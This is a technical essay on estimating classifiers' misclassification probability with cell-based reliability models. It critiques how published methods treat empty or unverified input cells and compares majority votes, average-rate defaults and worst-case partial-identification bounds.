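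A two-dimensional example shows how cells can be unanimously wrong. If 2,000 points were spread evenly over the unit square, neighbours would be about 0.022 apart, or more than five cell widths. A learned border could then run several cells away from the true one without misclassifying any of these points. If the true border ran straight from top to bottom and the learned one were on average 0.01 away from it, the classifier would mislabel about 1% of inputs under an even operational profile. Nearly all of the affected cells would be empty and unanimous, so the vote would assign them a failure rate of zero. It would count errors only in cells that the learned border crosses, for a total of roughly 0.1% of inputs.

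That remaining 0.1% depends on the cell size. Halving the cells' side length would roughly halve it, because the strip of cells along the learned border would be half as wide, but the classifier's true error rate would still be 1%.

### Three experiments in two dimensions

Zhao and colleagues applied the model to the Siemens data and to two synthetic datasets, one sparse and one dense. In all three cases the estimated pmi was lower than the classifier's error on a test set. Dong and colleagues report the same figures.

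| Dataset | Training error | Test error | Estimated pmi | Test error divided by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 0.0005 | 0.0180 | 0.0049 | 3.7 |
| Sparse synthetic | 0.0037 | 0.0800 | 0.0083 | 9.7 |
| Dense synthetic | 0.0004 | 0.0079 | 0.0052 | 1.5 |

The 97.5% upper bounds are all less than 1% above the estimates, so they are also well below the test errors.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the low estimates to the classifiers' robustness. The unweighted average over cells is even lower than the estimated pmi in each case, which they take to mean that the classifiers give stable answers in small regions. They attribute the closer agreement on the dense dataset to its richer data. They also point to their image classifiers, which are less robust and have an estimated pmi higher than the test error (0.0365 versus 0.0235 for MNIST, and 0.2344 versus 0.0853 for CIFAR-10).

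This explanation accounts for the low rates within cells but not for the disagreement with the test error. As Zhao and colleagues note, ordinary accuracy testing also estimates pmi, provided that the test set represents the OP. The classifier's robustness would affect both estimates. If they differ by a factor of almost ten, at least one must be inaccurate.

The vote is a plausible cause of the gap, although neither paper tests this inference. If the test errors are accurate, empty cells where the vote is unanimous but wrong would have to hold only 1.3% of the operational probability to explain the whole gap for the Siemens data. The figure is 7.2% for the sparse dataset and 0.3% for the dense one. The gap is largest where data are sparse, as one would expect if the errors lie between the data points. But a classifier trained on sparse data is also likely to be worse overall, and three datasets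 are too few to separate the two effects.

Other causes could contribute. The test points may come from a different distribution than the estimated OP, or the smoothed density may give too little weight to the area around the border. Density leakage past the edges of the square would also lower the estimates, but not by enough to explain the first two rows. Chance could also play a part if the test set is small. If the true rate were 0.0049, the probability of 18 or more errors in 1,000 test points, enough to match the Siemens result, would be about four in a million. But a test error of 0.0180 could also mean two errors in 111 points, and at the same true rate, the probability of two or more errors in a set that size would be about 10%.

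An assessor with a labelled test set can check the vote by comparing the correct label of each test point in an empty cell with the label that won the vote there. If most of the misclassified test points lie in cells where the wrong label won, the vote explains most of the gap.

Dong and colleagues applied their method to CORONET, a decision tool that predicts the severity of COVID-19 in cancer patients from 11 inputs. Their estimate matched one from 100,000 plain Monte Carlo samples. The match supports their sampling method, but the comparison could have exposed wrong labels only if an independent source had labelled the Monte Carlo samples.

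### Whether the classifier's answers can reveal a wrong vote

Zhao and colleagues concede that their assumption is strong if the input space contains "failure regions", where the classifier does worse than random labelling. They call for a new mechanism to detect such regions and for more spending on labels, for example from human labellers. A mechanism that needed no labels would be much cheaper, and several recent papers study how to evaluate a classifier from its answers alone.

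*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025) examines a similar use of majority votes. Seven large language models judged, ten times per item, whether a proposed answer to a reasoning question matched a reference answer. On the balanced part of the data, ten repeated judgments carried as much information as one or two independent ones. A classifier's predictions for points in the same small cell are probably even less independent, so drawing more points would add little evidence about the correct label.

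They also simulated counting errors by treating the majority answer as the truth. The true total error rate, the sum of the false acceptance and false rejection rates, was 0.25. When judgments were independent, the estimate was almost exact. When judgments of the same item had a correlation of 0.9, the average estimate was only 0.032.

Zhang and Martinez propose a statistical model that estimates the correlation along with the error rates. At a correlation of 0.5 it removes most of the bias, but at 0.9 its average estimate is still only 0.063. They prove that when the correlation is exactly one, no number of judgments is enough to determine the error rates. Much the same is true of a unanimous cell. Their model also has to assume that the language model accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, because without labels it cannot distinguish a systematically wrong language model from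 a good one with the two answers swapped.

*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) compares several classifiers and uses the pattern of their answers to narrow down the possible evaluations, instead of estimating a single error rate. For example, if two classifiers disagree on 4% of the inputs in a cell, at least one of them is wrong on each, so their error rates must add up to at least 4%. Agreement doesn't show that the classifiers are right, because they may all be wrong together, and the paper warns against using agreement to track performance. A reliability claim needs an upper limit on the error rate, but this evidence gives only a lower one.

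Talwar (2026) proves a more general limit in *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*. If an evaluator's labelled examples leave the correct label open for some inputs that occur in use, running the classifier on unlabelled inputs, however many, cannot by itself reduce the evaluator's error to zero. In the proof, Talwar chooses the true labelling rule at random and gives the classifier a random rule that fits the same labelled examples. The classifier is always right if the two rules coincide and sometimes wrong otherwise, but the evaluator sees the same answers in both cases. An empty cell where the classifier gives every input the same label is a small example, since the true failure rate there could be 0 or 1.

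Getting around this limit requires knowing more about the true labelling rule. Talwar shows that unlabelled queries can help for some restricted families of rules, once the evaluator has enough labels to determine which rule applies. If the Siemens border were known to be a straight line, a few labelled points close to it would determine the labels of most empty cells. But in the challenge, the opponent can choose any subset of the square. An assessor could make a similar assumption about a real application, but would have to justify it from knowledge of the domain, because the classifier's answers cannot confirm it.

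### Labels from people

None of these methods removes the vote's bias without labels or an assumption that substitutes for them. Human labelling removes this bias wherever a person can identify the correct label. This is not always possible for image cells, because a random point in an empty cell may show nothing recognisable.

The assessor does not have to label every empty cell, because the weighted sum depends only on their combined error. The results of Zhang and Martinez suggest that a few labels can make estimates of such totals much more accurate. In seven settings where the language models accepted wrong answers at least as often as right ones, revealing the true labels of 10% of the items cut the average error in the estimated share of right answers from 0.273 to 0.040. The labelled items were chosen to match the true proportions, so a random sample would do somewhat worse. The labels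 did little to show which of the remaining items were right.

The assessor could sample empty cells at random, in proportion to their operational weights, and have a person label a point in each. If the vote agreed with the person in all of 300 sampled cells, the binomial formula from the previous section would give an upper limit of about 1% on the weighted share of wrong votes, with 95% confidence. If the empty cells held 15% of the operational probability, the error missed by relying on the vote would be at most 0.0015, which is more than the 0.001 that Siemens suggests as a target for the whole classifier. With 3,000 sampled cells and no disagreement, the limit would fall to 0.00015.

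These limits are only as accurate as the weights, which come from a smoothed density in regions without data. The assessor can avoid relying on the weights by waiting for operational inputs to fall in the empty cells and having people label those inputs. The share that the classifier gets wrong directly estimates its failure rate there, and the assessor no longer needs the vote.

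## Assuming that unobserved cells behave like observed ones

An assessor who has no labels for the unverified cells and does not trust the classifier's vote there can assume that those cells fail as often as the verified ones. This sets the default rate w equal to λ_V. Making this assumption requires no further testing, and an assessor can build it into a calculation without stating it.

### The average rate as an explicit default

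When an assessor can test only the most probable cells, *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* offers two options for the remaining cells: a worst-case rate such as 1, or an average based on the cells already evaluated. Zhao and colleagues describe both choices as conservative. A rate of 1 is, but an average is conservative only if the remaining cells fail no more often than the evaluated ones.

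Putting w = λ_V into the identity from the first section gives

λ = (1 − u) λ_V + u λ_V = λ_V

The unverified mass cancels. The estimate would be the same whether the evaluated cells held 99% of the OP or 9%.

The choice of average also matters. λ_V weights each cell by its share of the OP, whereas a plain average counts all cells equally. For the 170,000 MNIST cells that Zhao and colleagues evaluated, the plain average is 0.1066 and the weighted figure is 0.0365. This suggests that the classifier fails more often in less probable cells. If so, λ_V is too low for the remaining cells, which are even less probable. But Zhao and colleagues don't say whether they divided the weighted sum by the total weight of the evaluated cells. If they didn't, some of the gap arises because the weights sum to less than one, and the calculation in effect assumed that the classifier never fails in the remaining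 cells.

### How a division removes unobserved inputs

For images, Dong and colleagues use an estimator that makes the same assumption implicitly. From a list of n small regions, one per data point, they draw k at random with replacement, estimate the failure rate λ_i of each, and calculate

estimate of λ = Σ Op_i λ_i / Σ Op_i

Both sums run over the k drawn regions only. Three invented regions show what the division does.

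| Region | Op_i | λ_i | Op_i λ_i |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.006 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Total | 0.9 | | 0.016 |

The estimate is 0.016/0.9, or 0.0178, which leaves out the other 10% of operational inputs. Including them makes the weighted sum 0.016 + 0.1 λ_U, which equals 0.0178 only if λ_U is also 0.0178. If the classifier failed on 20% of those inputs, λ would be 0.036, about twice the estimate.

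Dividing all three weights by 1,000 would leave the estimate at 0.0178, because the factor cancels. The regions would then hold less than 0.1% of the OP, and the estimate would cover the rest without any evidence about it.

When an assessor evaluates only k of the n listed regions, the weighted sum over those k is too small to represent the whole list. Dividing by the total weight of those k regions corrects for this. But if the assessor then reports the result as λ, they are also applying it to every input outside the list.

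### The sampling frame and the population

A sampling frame can leave out part of the population a survey is meant to describe. A telephone survey that draws from a directory collects no data on people who aren't listed, however many calls it makes. Here the population is all the cells that cover the input space, and the frame is the n regions around data points. Dong and colleagues draw this distinction in a footnote.

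If the assessor evaluated every region in the frame perfectly, the remaining error would be

λ_V − λ = u (λ_V − λ_U)

This follows from the identity, which does not contain k. More draws bring the estimate closer to λ_V but do not reduce the gap between λ_V and λ.

The published variance is

(1/(k − 1)) × [Σ Op_i λ_i² / Σ Op_i − (estimate of λ)²]

It measures how much the failure rates differ among the drawn regions, and it shrinks as k grows. Regions outside the frame cannot affect it. For the three invented regions, the standard deviation is 0.0087 and the 97.5% upper bound is 0.035. A normal approximation is crude with three regions, but the weights cancel in the same way with any number of regions. If the missing 10% of inputs failed 20% of the time, the true rate would be 0.036, which exceeds the bound. The bound would still be 0.035 if the regions held less than 0.1% of the OP.

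Dong and colleagues assume that drawing k regions is the main source of uncertainty, and they defend this assumption for k much smaller than n. As k grows, the sampling error shrinks and errors in the frame make up more of the total uncertainty.

The variance can also misstate the sampling error, because dividing by k − 1 treats every region as equally informative. Suppose one region holds half the total weight and 1,000 others share the rest equally. These 1,001 regions carry about as much information as four equally weighted ones, by the usual formula for effective sample size, (Σ Op_i)²/Σ Op_i².

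The frame can omit regions even where data exist. For the underwater vehicle described below, Dong and colleagues discarded images with more than one label before estimating the class separation, to simplify the calculation. If the frame also omits these images, the reliability estimate does not cover scenes with several objects, which a vehicle inspecting an industrial site would presumably encounter.

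Dong and colleagues also build the regions in the frame around reconstructed images rather than the original photographs. They compress each photograph with a variational autoencoder and decode it into a cleaner version. For the underwater images, the autoencoder's reconstruction loss on test data is 0.003. If this is the mean squared difference per pixel value, on the same scale as the region's radius of 0.06, the typical difference is about 0.055. A photograph is inside its region only if none of its nearly 200,000 pixel values differs from the reconstruction by more than the radius. In that case, most of the original photographs would fall outside their own regions.

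### Experiments on images and robots

Dong and colleagues applied the estimator to MNIST, CIFAR-10 and two robots. For each, they compared a normally trained model with one trained adversarially, that is, on deliberately perturbed images to make it more robust. They plotted the estimated pmi, its variance and the 97.5% bound as they drew more regions, and included the unweighted average failure rate for comparison.

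The table gives the figures they report for the two image datasets.

| Dataset | Training | Regions drawn (k) | Estimated pmi | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Normal | 70,000 | 0.000474 | 0.0235 |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 70,000 | 0.000177 | 0.0212 |
| CIFAR-10 | Normal | 25,000 | 0.3152 | 0.0854 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 25,000 | 0.0968 | 0.1628 |

On MNIST, the variance oscillated as k grew and the upper bound stayed fairly loose. Dong and colleagues attribute this to very uneven weights. The CIFAR-10 weights were more even, so the weighted and unweighted estimates were closer.

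The underwater vehicle was a simulated BlueROV2 that had to recognise six objects, including a pipe, an oil barrel and its docking cage. The assessment sampled regions around images collected in simulated missions. The weights were again fairly even. Adversarial training improved the estimated reliability.

The ground robot, a physical Jackal, had to recognise five traffic signs. All its estimates converged, and their variance fell as k grew. Adversarial training appeared to risk making this system less reliable. It had lowered the detector's mean average precision, a standard accuracy score for object detection, from 0.99 to 0.80 on test data.

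Convergence shows that k is large enough to estimate the average over the frame. The estimate would converge whether the frame held 99% of the OP or almost none. To see how much the result depends on the frame, an assessor would have to vary n instead, for example by building the list from half the data and checking whether the estimate changes after adding the other half.

Two assessments of MNIST suggest that such choices matter a great deal. The classifier that Zhao and colleagues assessed has the same training and test errors as the normally trained one in the table, and may well be the same model. Its estimated pmi was 0.0365, 77 times higher than the estimate in the table. The earlier assessment ranked cells in the compressed space, while the later one drew regions around individual images, and they used different cell sizes. A confidence bound from either method would not account for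 this difference.

### How the weights favour common inputs twice

The MNIST estimate is probably low because of how the regions enter the frame. Dong and colleagues assume that the data come from the OP, so a common kind of input already contributes more regions to the frame, and the estimator then also gives each of those regions a higher weight.

Suppose that half the cells share 90% of the OP and the other half share 10%, and that there are far more cells than data points. The classifier fails on 0.1% of inputs in the common cells and 5% in the rare ones, so λ is 0.0059. About 10% of the listed regions will be rare, matching their share of the OP, so a plain average over the list would equal λ. But each common region has nine times the weight of a rare one, so the rare regions receive only 1.2% of the total weight. The weighted estimate is 0.0016, less than a third of the true rate.

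The figure of 0.0016 is correct for the listed regions taken together but not for λ, because nearly all the probability lies in unlisted cells, where rare inputs make up a larger share.

The MNIST results fit this pattern. Dong and colleagues found that the unweighted average settled above the test error of 0.0235, while the weighted estimate was 0.000474. The weights lowered the estimate by a factor of at least about 50. If the data represent the OP and hardly any regions overlap, the unweighted average is the better estimate of pmi.

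### Error rates away from the data

λ_V is a fair guess for λ_U if classifiers do no worse on inputs unlike those already collected. One indication that they do worse is that the same MNIST classifier mislabels 0.51% of its training images and 2.35% of its test images, a rate 4.6 times as high. The MNIST frame evidently included the 60,000 training images, since 70,000 regions were drawn, but a new operational image is more like a test image.

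If unverified inputs fail r times as often as verified ones, λ is 1 + u(r − 1) times λ_V. With r = 4.6, the true rate would be 3.6% higher than the average-rate estimate at u = 0.01 and 2.8 times the estimate at u = 0.5.

*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) tested whether distance from typical examples predicts errors on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. The classifier got 708 of 10,000 test images wrong. For each image, Gogulapati measured the distance between the network's internal representation of it and the average representation of correctly classified examples of the predicted class. A randomly chosen misclassified image was farther away than a randomly chosen correct one about 82% of the time. This supports a link between distance and error, but the result comes from a single training run. The test also measured distance from the centre of a class, and an image far from the centre can still be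 close to some data point.

The effect is larger for deliberately altered images. In *Generalization is not a universal guarantee*, Schreyer, Anderson and Thompson (2025) flipped, inverted, blurred and stretched MNIST test images and added noise to them. The more severe changes moved images into sparser parts of a compressed space. A separate classifier's F1 score, which combines missed and false detections, fell from 0.99 on the original images to 0.76 on the altered ones. Removing the images least similar to the training data raised it to 0.90. Few real inputs are as distorted as an inverted digit, so these results are weak evidence about the typical empty cell. However, removing the least similar images also improved results on unaltered test images.

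The pattern also appears in data other than photographs. In *ToxLens*, Strømme, de Sá and Ascher (2026) predicted 11 kinds of toxicity from molecular structure. Their model was better at telling toxic molecules from non-toxic ones when the molecules were more similar to the training data.

A classifier can also remain accurate on data unlike its training data. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on simulated radar images with heavy added noise. A nearest-neighbour test flagged 48% to 92% of the noise-free simulated images as outliers, depending on the model, yet accuracy on them stayed high. The same test flagged only 16% to 32% of the real radar images, where accuracy was lower. The noise-free images were unlike the training data but probably easier to classify. Rainey and colleagues conclude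 that outlier detection cannot replace measuring performance.

In the Siemens example, λ_V could also overstate the failure rate in the sparse areas, because the measured errors cluster where the data are densest. It would do so if the majority votes in the empty cells are right.

Together, these results make it more likely than not that classifiers fail more often on unobserved inputs than on observed ones, but they do not provide a multiplier that an assessor could apply to another classifier.

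### When the assumption is defensible

The assumption is safest when the assessor chooses at random which cells to evaluate. If they can evaluate only 25,000 of 60,000 listed cells, the skipped cells then have the same expected average as the evaluated ones, and a suitable variance formula accounts for the difference due to chance. The assessor must not afterwards drop cells for reasons connected to the classifier's errors. For example, if the robustness test keeps timing out in difficult cells, leaving those out would make the estimate too low.

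An assessor with a limited budget may also evaluate the most probable cells first, deliberately leaving out the least probable ones. Applying the average failure rate of the evaluated cells to the rest is then reasonable only if failure rates do not depend on how probable a cell is. The assessor can check for a trend by comparing the more probable half of the evaluated cells with the less probable half, but the trend may not continue into the cells left out.

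The assumption is harder to defend for cells without data. These cells are mostly improbable, and the classifier often had little training data for rare inputs.

Data collection can also leave gaps. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) notes that deployment records may contain few examples of important groups of tasks, and that recorded feedback may be selective. It cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another. If the records covered only the first kind of question, the average-rate default would assign the second an error rate of 9.1% instead of 44.8%. The evaluation comes from *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025), which uses benchmark datasets as sampling frames and their sizes as a substitute for the OP. Such an estimate has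 the same weakness as one built on image regions, because it cannot reflect tasks that no benchmark includes.

An assessor can weaken the assumption by applying it separately to common and rare cells. Suppose evaluated common cells hold 85% of the OP and fail at a rate of 0.001, evaluated rare cells hold 5% and fail at 0.01, and the unevaluated 10% are all rare. Assigning the unevaluated cells the OP-weighted average rate of all evaluated cells gives λ = 0.0015. Assigning them the rate of the evaluated rare cells gives 0.00235, 57% higher. The assessor must still assume that evaluated and unevaluated rare cells are alike, but this is more plausible than assuming that all cells are.

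The assessor can estimate λ_U for empty cells from a labelled test set that played no part in training. As in the Good–Turing estimator, points that are alone in their cells stand in for inputs that land in empty ones. The share of these singletons that the classifier mislabels approximates its failure rate in empty cells. If it mislabels 6 of 150 singletons, the estimate is 4%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.5% to 8.5%, so a λ_V of 0.5% would be a poor default for empty cells.

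If regions were as small as those Dong and colleagues use for images, nearly every test image would be a singleton. The estimate of λ_U would then be close to the ordinary test error, which for their normally trained MNIST classifier is 0.0235 rather than 0.000474.

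## Counting unverified probability as failure

An assessor can avoid assumptions about the unverified cells by treating every input in them as misclassified, which sets the default rate w to 1. The result is an upper limit on pmi rather than a best guess, because hardly any classifier would be wrong on all of those inputs.

Zhao and colleagues assign a failure rate of 1 to cross-boundary cells to avoid choosing between the conflicting labels, and Dong and colleagues do the same. Zhao and colleagues also propose this rule for the cells left over when an assessor evaluates only the most probable ones, such as those that together hold 99% of the OP. Neither paper applies the rule to empty cells, which get their labels from the classifier's own vote. The estimator that Dong and colleagues use for images has no term for regions outside its list, so it doesn't count their probability as failure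 either.

Cross-boundary cells may be rare at first, but they can later raise the failure estimate considerably. The Siemens grid had none, so the rule did not affect the published estimate. But a border running from the top edge to the bottom crosses at least 250 of the 62,500 cells. If later data revealed 250 such cells and the OP were spread evenly across the grid, they would hold 0.4% of the probability. Setting their failure rates to 1 would then raise the estimate by as much as 0.004, four times the target of 0.001 that Siemens suggests, even if the classifier followed the border perfectly.

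### The interval that needs no assumption

The identity from the first section is λ = (1 − u) λ_V + u λ_U. Setting the unmeasured λ_U to its lowest and highest possible values, 0 and 1, gives

(1 − u) λ_V ≤ λ ≤ (1 − u) λ_V + u

The lower end of the interval corresponds to a classifier that never fails on unverified inputs, and the upper end to one that always fails on them, which is the rule w = 1. The width of the interval is u.

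Researchers who work with missing data have long used the same interval. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, considers a random sample in which some outcomes are missing. From the data, we learn the distribution of the observed outcomes and the share that is missing, but nothing about the missing outcomes, so they could contribute anything from zero to the whole missing share to any probability. If the outcome is whether the classifier mislabels an input, and it is missing whenever the input falls outside the verified cells, Manski's bound becomes the interval above.

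*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) traces the bound to a 1989 paper by Manski and presents it as sharp, meaning that every value in the interval is consistent with the evidence. Narrowing the interval therefore requires new data or a further assumption. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) derives the interval's width for the average of an outcome with M possible values as M − 1 times the missing probability. With two values, success and failure, the width equals the missing probability.

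Assigning the average rate to unverified cells amounts to assuming that data are missing at random, meaning that whether an outcome is missing has nothing to do with its value. Under this assumption, the interval shrinks to a single number. Manski argues that the assumption is rarely credible for passively observed data and is uncontroversial only in ideal randomised experiments. This agrees with the previous section, where averaging was safest if the assessor had randomly chosen which cells to evaluate.

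Manski also separates statistical imprecision, which shrinks as the sample grows, from identification problems, which would remain even in an infinite sample. More tests in the verified cells reduce only the imprecision in λ_V. The analogy with surveys is imperfect because a larger survey with the same rate of non-response leaves the interval just as wide, whereas more labelled operational data can narrow it by filling empty cells.

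Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024) use similar accounting to verify neural networks in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*. Their algorithm bounds the probability that a network's output meets a stated condition. It starts with a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 1, and splits the input space into boxes. If it can prove that the condition holds throughout a box, it adds the box's probability to the lower bound. If it can prove that the condition fails throughout a box, it subtracts that probability from the upper bound. The gap between the bounds is the total probability of the undecided boxes.

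Boetius and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, further splitting makes the limits converge. This works because a program can check their condition for any input. More computing time cannot do the same for an empty cell, because the correct label is missing.

### No claim can be lower than the unverified mass

The upper end of the interval is u + (1 − u) λ_V, which is never below u and equals u only if the classifier makes no errors in the verified cells. An assessor who has verified 99% of the OP and counts the rest as failure therefore cannot claim a pmi below 0.01, however good the classifier is. To claim 0.001, the assessor would have to verify at least 99.9% of the OP. The 99% that Zhao and colleagues give as an example threshold would be too low for that claim.

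Reaching such coverage takes a lot of operational data. Under this rule, a fresh input outside the verified cells counts the same as an error in an ordinary accuracy test. As calculated earlier, if about 3,000 fresh inputs all land in verified cells, we can say with 95% confidence that u is below 0.001. But an ordinary test of 3,000 labelled inputs with no errors would show with the same confidence that λ itself is below 0.001.

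The cell-based model therefore doesn't reduce the number of fresh operational inputs that an assessor needs for a given target. Its advantage is that these inputs need no labels. If labels are easy to obtain, the ordinary test supports the same claim with fewer assumptions. An assessor could also estimate u from a smoothed density, without fresh inputs, but the claim would then depend on the smoothing.

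### How much of the result comes from the default

For any default rate w, the reported figure is

λ(w) = (1 − u) λ_V + u w

The table shows an invented classifier with λ_V = 0.002 and u = 0.01.

| Default rate w | Assumed behaviour on unverified inputs | Reported figure | Share of the figure due to the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | Fails as often as on verified inputs | 0.0020 | 1% |
| 0.1 | Fails on one input in ten | 0.0030 | 34% |
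| 0.5 | Guesses at random between two classes | 0.0070 | 72% |
| 1 | Always fails | 0.0120 | 83% |

The assessor has verified 99% of the operational probability, yet the choice of default changes the result by a factor of six. With w = 1, the default makes up more than half of the result once u exceeds λ_V/(1 + λ_V), which is close to λ_V when errors are rare. This threshold falls as the classifier improves, so a smaller unverified probability is enough for the default to dominate.

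This makes the upper limit a poor way to compare classifiers. If a developer halved λ_V to 0.001, the limit would fall only from 0.0120 to 0.0110, or about 8%. Halving u instead would lower it by 42%.

The same formula shows how much unverified mass a target T allows. Setting λ(w) to at most T and solving for u gives

u ≤ (T − λ_V)/(w − λ_V)

This holds when λ_V is below T and T is below w. If λ_V is above T, a default higher than λ_V cannot bring the figure down to the target. The first section's invented classifier had λ_V = 0.0005, u = 0.01 and a target of 0.001. With w = 1, it could meet the target only if its unverified mass were at most 0.05%, a twentieth of its actual 1%. The limit would be 0.5% with w = 0.1 and 5.3% with w = 0.01. An assessor can use the formula before testing starts to decide whether the target is achievable.

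When the assessor verifies one more cell, a measured rate replaces the default, and the reported figure falls by

Op_i (w − λ_i)

With w = 1, this gain is close to Op_i for any cell where the classifier is mostly right. The assessor should therefore start with the most probable cells, as Zhao and colleagues recommend. Boetius and colleagues select boxes in the same order because deciding the most probable boxes would improve their limits the most. If some cells take much more effort to verify than others, the assessor should rank all cells by gain per unit of effort.

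The gain can't be negative when w = 1, because λ_i is never above 1, but it can be with a lower default. If the default is fixed at 0.002 and a cell turns out to have a failure rate of 0.05, verifying it raises the reported figure. An assessor under pressure to meet a target would then benefit from leaving difficult cells unverified. Counting unverified cells as failures removes this incentive.

The gains shrink quickly when the OP is uneven. Under the concentrated profile from the first section, 500 cells hold 99% of the probability, and verifying them lowers u from 100% to 1%. Lowering it to 0.1% would take another 55,800 cells. The computing would take about 37 minutes at the 0.04 seconds per cell that Zhao and colleagues report for the Siemens data, but most of these cells would be empty, so somebody would also have to find a correct label for each.

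### The rule applied to published estimates

Zhao and colleagues report no results that count leftover cells as failures. The table shows how three of their estimates would change if each were the failure rate of verified cells and the unverified probability mass were 1%.

| Dataset | Published estimate | With 1% counted as failure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 0.0049 | 0.0148 | Triples |
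| MNIST | 0.0365 | 0.0462 | +26% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.2344 | 0.2421 | +3% |

The same 1% dominates the result for the Siemens classifier but hardly matters for CIFAR-10, where the measured failure rate is already over 20%. The choice of default therefore makes little difference when assessing a poor classifier, but it matters a great deal for the classifiers that safety-related applications need.

The 1% is hypothetical, because Zhao and colleagues do not report how much of the OP their evaluated image cells hold. Their estimates set at most a weak lower limit on that share. No cell can have a failure rate above 1, so a plain weighted sum cannot exceed the total weight of the cells in it. If the published figures are plain sums, the cells hold at least 3.7% of the OP for MNIST and 23.4% for CIFAR-10. If Zhao and colleagues divided by the total weight, the figures set no lower limit.

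For MNIST, the share could be close to one or close to zero, depending on the density. If the bumps were much narrower than a cell, nearly all the probability would lie in cells that contain images. There are at most 70,000 such cells, so the 170,000 evaluated cells could hold almost all of that probability.

At the other extreme, suppose the compressed images followed a standard normal distribution, which training a variational autoencoder usually pushes them towards. In eight dimensions, its density is at most (2π)^(−4), or about 0.00064. A cell with a side of 0.1 has a volume of 10^(−8), so 170,000 cells could hold only about one millionth of the OP. The interval for pmi would then run from almost 0 to almost 1.

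The actual weights were probably less even than in this second example. The weighted estimate for MNIST is about a third of the unweighted average, and nearly equal weights would not produce such a gap unless the figure is a plain sum. But a density made of narrow bumps only describes where past images fell. The assessor would have to count fresh images to find out whether they fall in the same cells.

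### Cells that are only partly proven

The rule also applies inside a single cell. Zhao and colleagues suggest formal verification as an alternative to testing random points. A verification tool can prove that the classifier gives the same label throughout some region, but this region is usually smaller than the cell. They write that the assessor can then conservatively set λ_i to the proportion of the cell that the proven region covers. Dong and colleagues repeat the advice.

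The published wording uses the proven share of a cell as its failure rate, which is backwards. If a tool proves that the classifier gives the correct label in 95% of a cell, and inputs are evenly spread within it, the failure rate is at most 5%. The conservative value is one minus the proven share, which counts the unproven part as failure. The wording is probably a slip, but following it literally would be dangerous when the proven region is small. A proof that covers 5% of a cell would give a failure rate of 5%, although the true rate could be as high as 95%.

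For images, the proven share of a cell will nearly always be small. Suppose the proven region has the same centre and shape as the cell and 90% of its radius. In two dimensions it fills 0.9², or 81%, of the cell. An MNIST image has 784 dimensions, and 0.9^784 is about 10^(−36). The conservative failure rate for that cell is effectively 1, while the published wording would make the classifier look almost perfect. The proven region would need 99.9% of the cell's radius to fill half of the cell.

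Boetius and colleagues split the unproven part into smaller boxes and verify those. This can help when there are few dimensions, but with 784 dimensions the number of boxes becomes as unmanageable as the number of cells in a full grid.

These shares of volume are also shares of probability only because both papers assume that inputs are spread evenly within a cell. Suppose instead that each pixel varied independently around the centre of the cell, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one-fifth of the cell's radius. The region with 90% of the radius would then hold about 99.5% of the cell's probability instead of 10^(−36). To use such a figure, an assessor would need the cell's correct label and evidence about how real inputs vary at this scale.

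### Whether the rule is too pessimistic

The obvious objection is that the upper limit is too high to be useful, because no real classifier fails on every unverified input. Statisticians have made the same complaint about worst-case bounds for surveys with missing data. William Cochran used such bounds in 1953 but abandoned them because the results were often very conservative, according to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023). Manski describes a related proposal that Cochran and two colleagues published in 1954 for measuring the largest possible error of a survey estimate, and notes that Cochran later judged the values too large to be useful.

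The objection holds for empty cells on a fine grid. If 10,000 data points came from an even profile on the Siemens grid, 85.2% of the operational probability would lie in empty cells. With a failure rate of 0.0049 in the occupied cells, the overall failure probability would be between 0.0007, if inputs in the empty cells never failed, and 0.853, if they always did. The real classifier's test error was 0.018. The upper limit of 0.853 is correct here but would not help anyone decide whether to use the classifier.

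Still, a wide interval does not justify reporting a single number from inside it. Manski replies to such complaints that researchers should accept weaker conclusions than they would like. Under his "Law of Decreasing Credibility", an inference becomes less credible as its assumptions become stronger. An assessor can start with the interval from w = 1 and add assumptions one at a time, so that readers can see how much each one narrows it.

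One candidate is the assumption, which Zhao and colleagues already make for the vote, that the classifier beats random guessing in every cell. With two classes, this means that no cell has a failure rate above 0.5, so w = 0.5 becomes the worst case. In the table of defaults above, this would lower the reported figure from 0.0120 to 0.0070. With ten classes it would help little, because random guessing fails 90% of the time. The assumption is hard to defend for tiny cells, but using it only to limit w is safer than using it to choose labels.

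Another way to narrow the interval is to ask why each cell is unverified. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016), a study of HIV prevalence in Malawi, tightens worst-case bounds by distinguishing several types of missing data and applying a partial version of the missing-at-random assumption. An assessor could apply a similar method to cells that are unverified for different reasons.

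Suppose the unverified 1% in the example has three parts: 0.6% in cells that the assessor skipped at random, 0.3% in empty cells, and 0.1% that is unexplained. The assessor might assign the average rate of 0.002 to the skipped cells, 0.5 to the empty ones and 1 to the rest. The reported figure would then be 0.0045, compared with 0.0120 if everything unverified counted as failure. About 80% of the difference comes from the skipped cells, where the assumed rate is easiest to defend because the cells were chosen at random.

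Some decisions don't require the upper limit. Manski favours the minimax-regret criterion, which selects the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best choice is smallest. Suppose that a new classifier's failure rate lies between 0.002 and 0.012, and that the system it would replace is known to fail at a rate of 0.008. Replacing the old system could raise the failure rate by at most 0.004, while keeping it could miss a reduction of up to 0.006. The new classifier is therefore the minimax-regret choice, although its worst-case failure rate is higher than the old system's rate.

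In a comparison like this, the criterion is equivalent to using the midpoint of the interval, or setting w to 0.5. It requires a known alternative and failures that are equally harmful in both systems. It does not help an assessor who has to show that pmi is below a fixed target, because every value in the interval must then be below that target.

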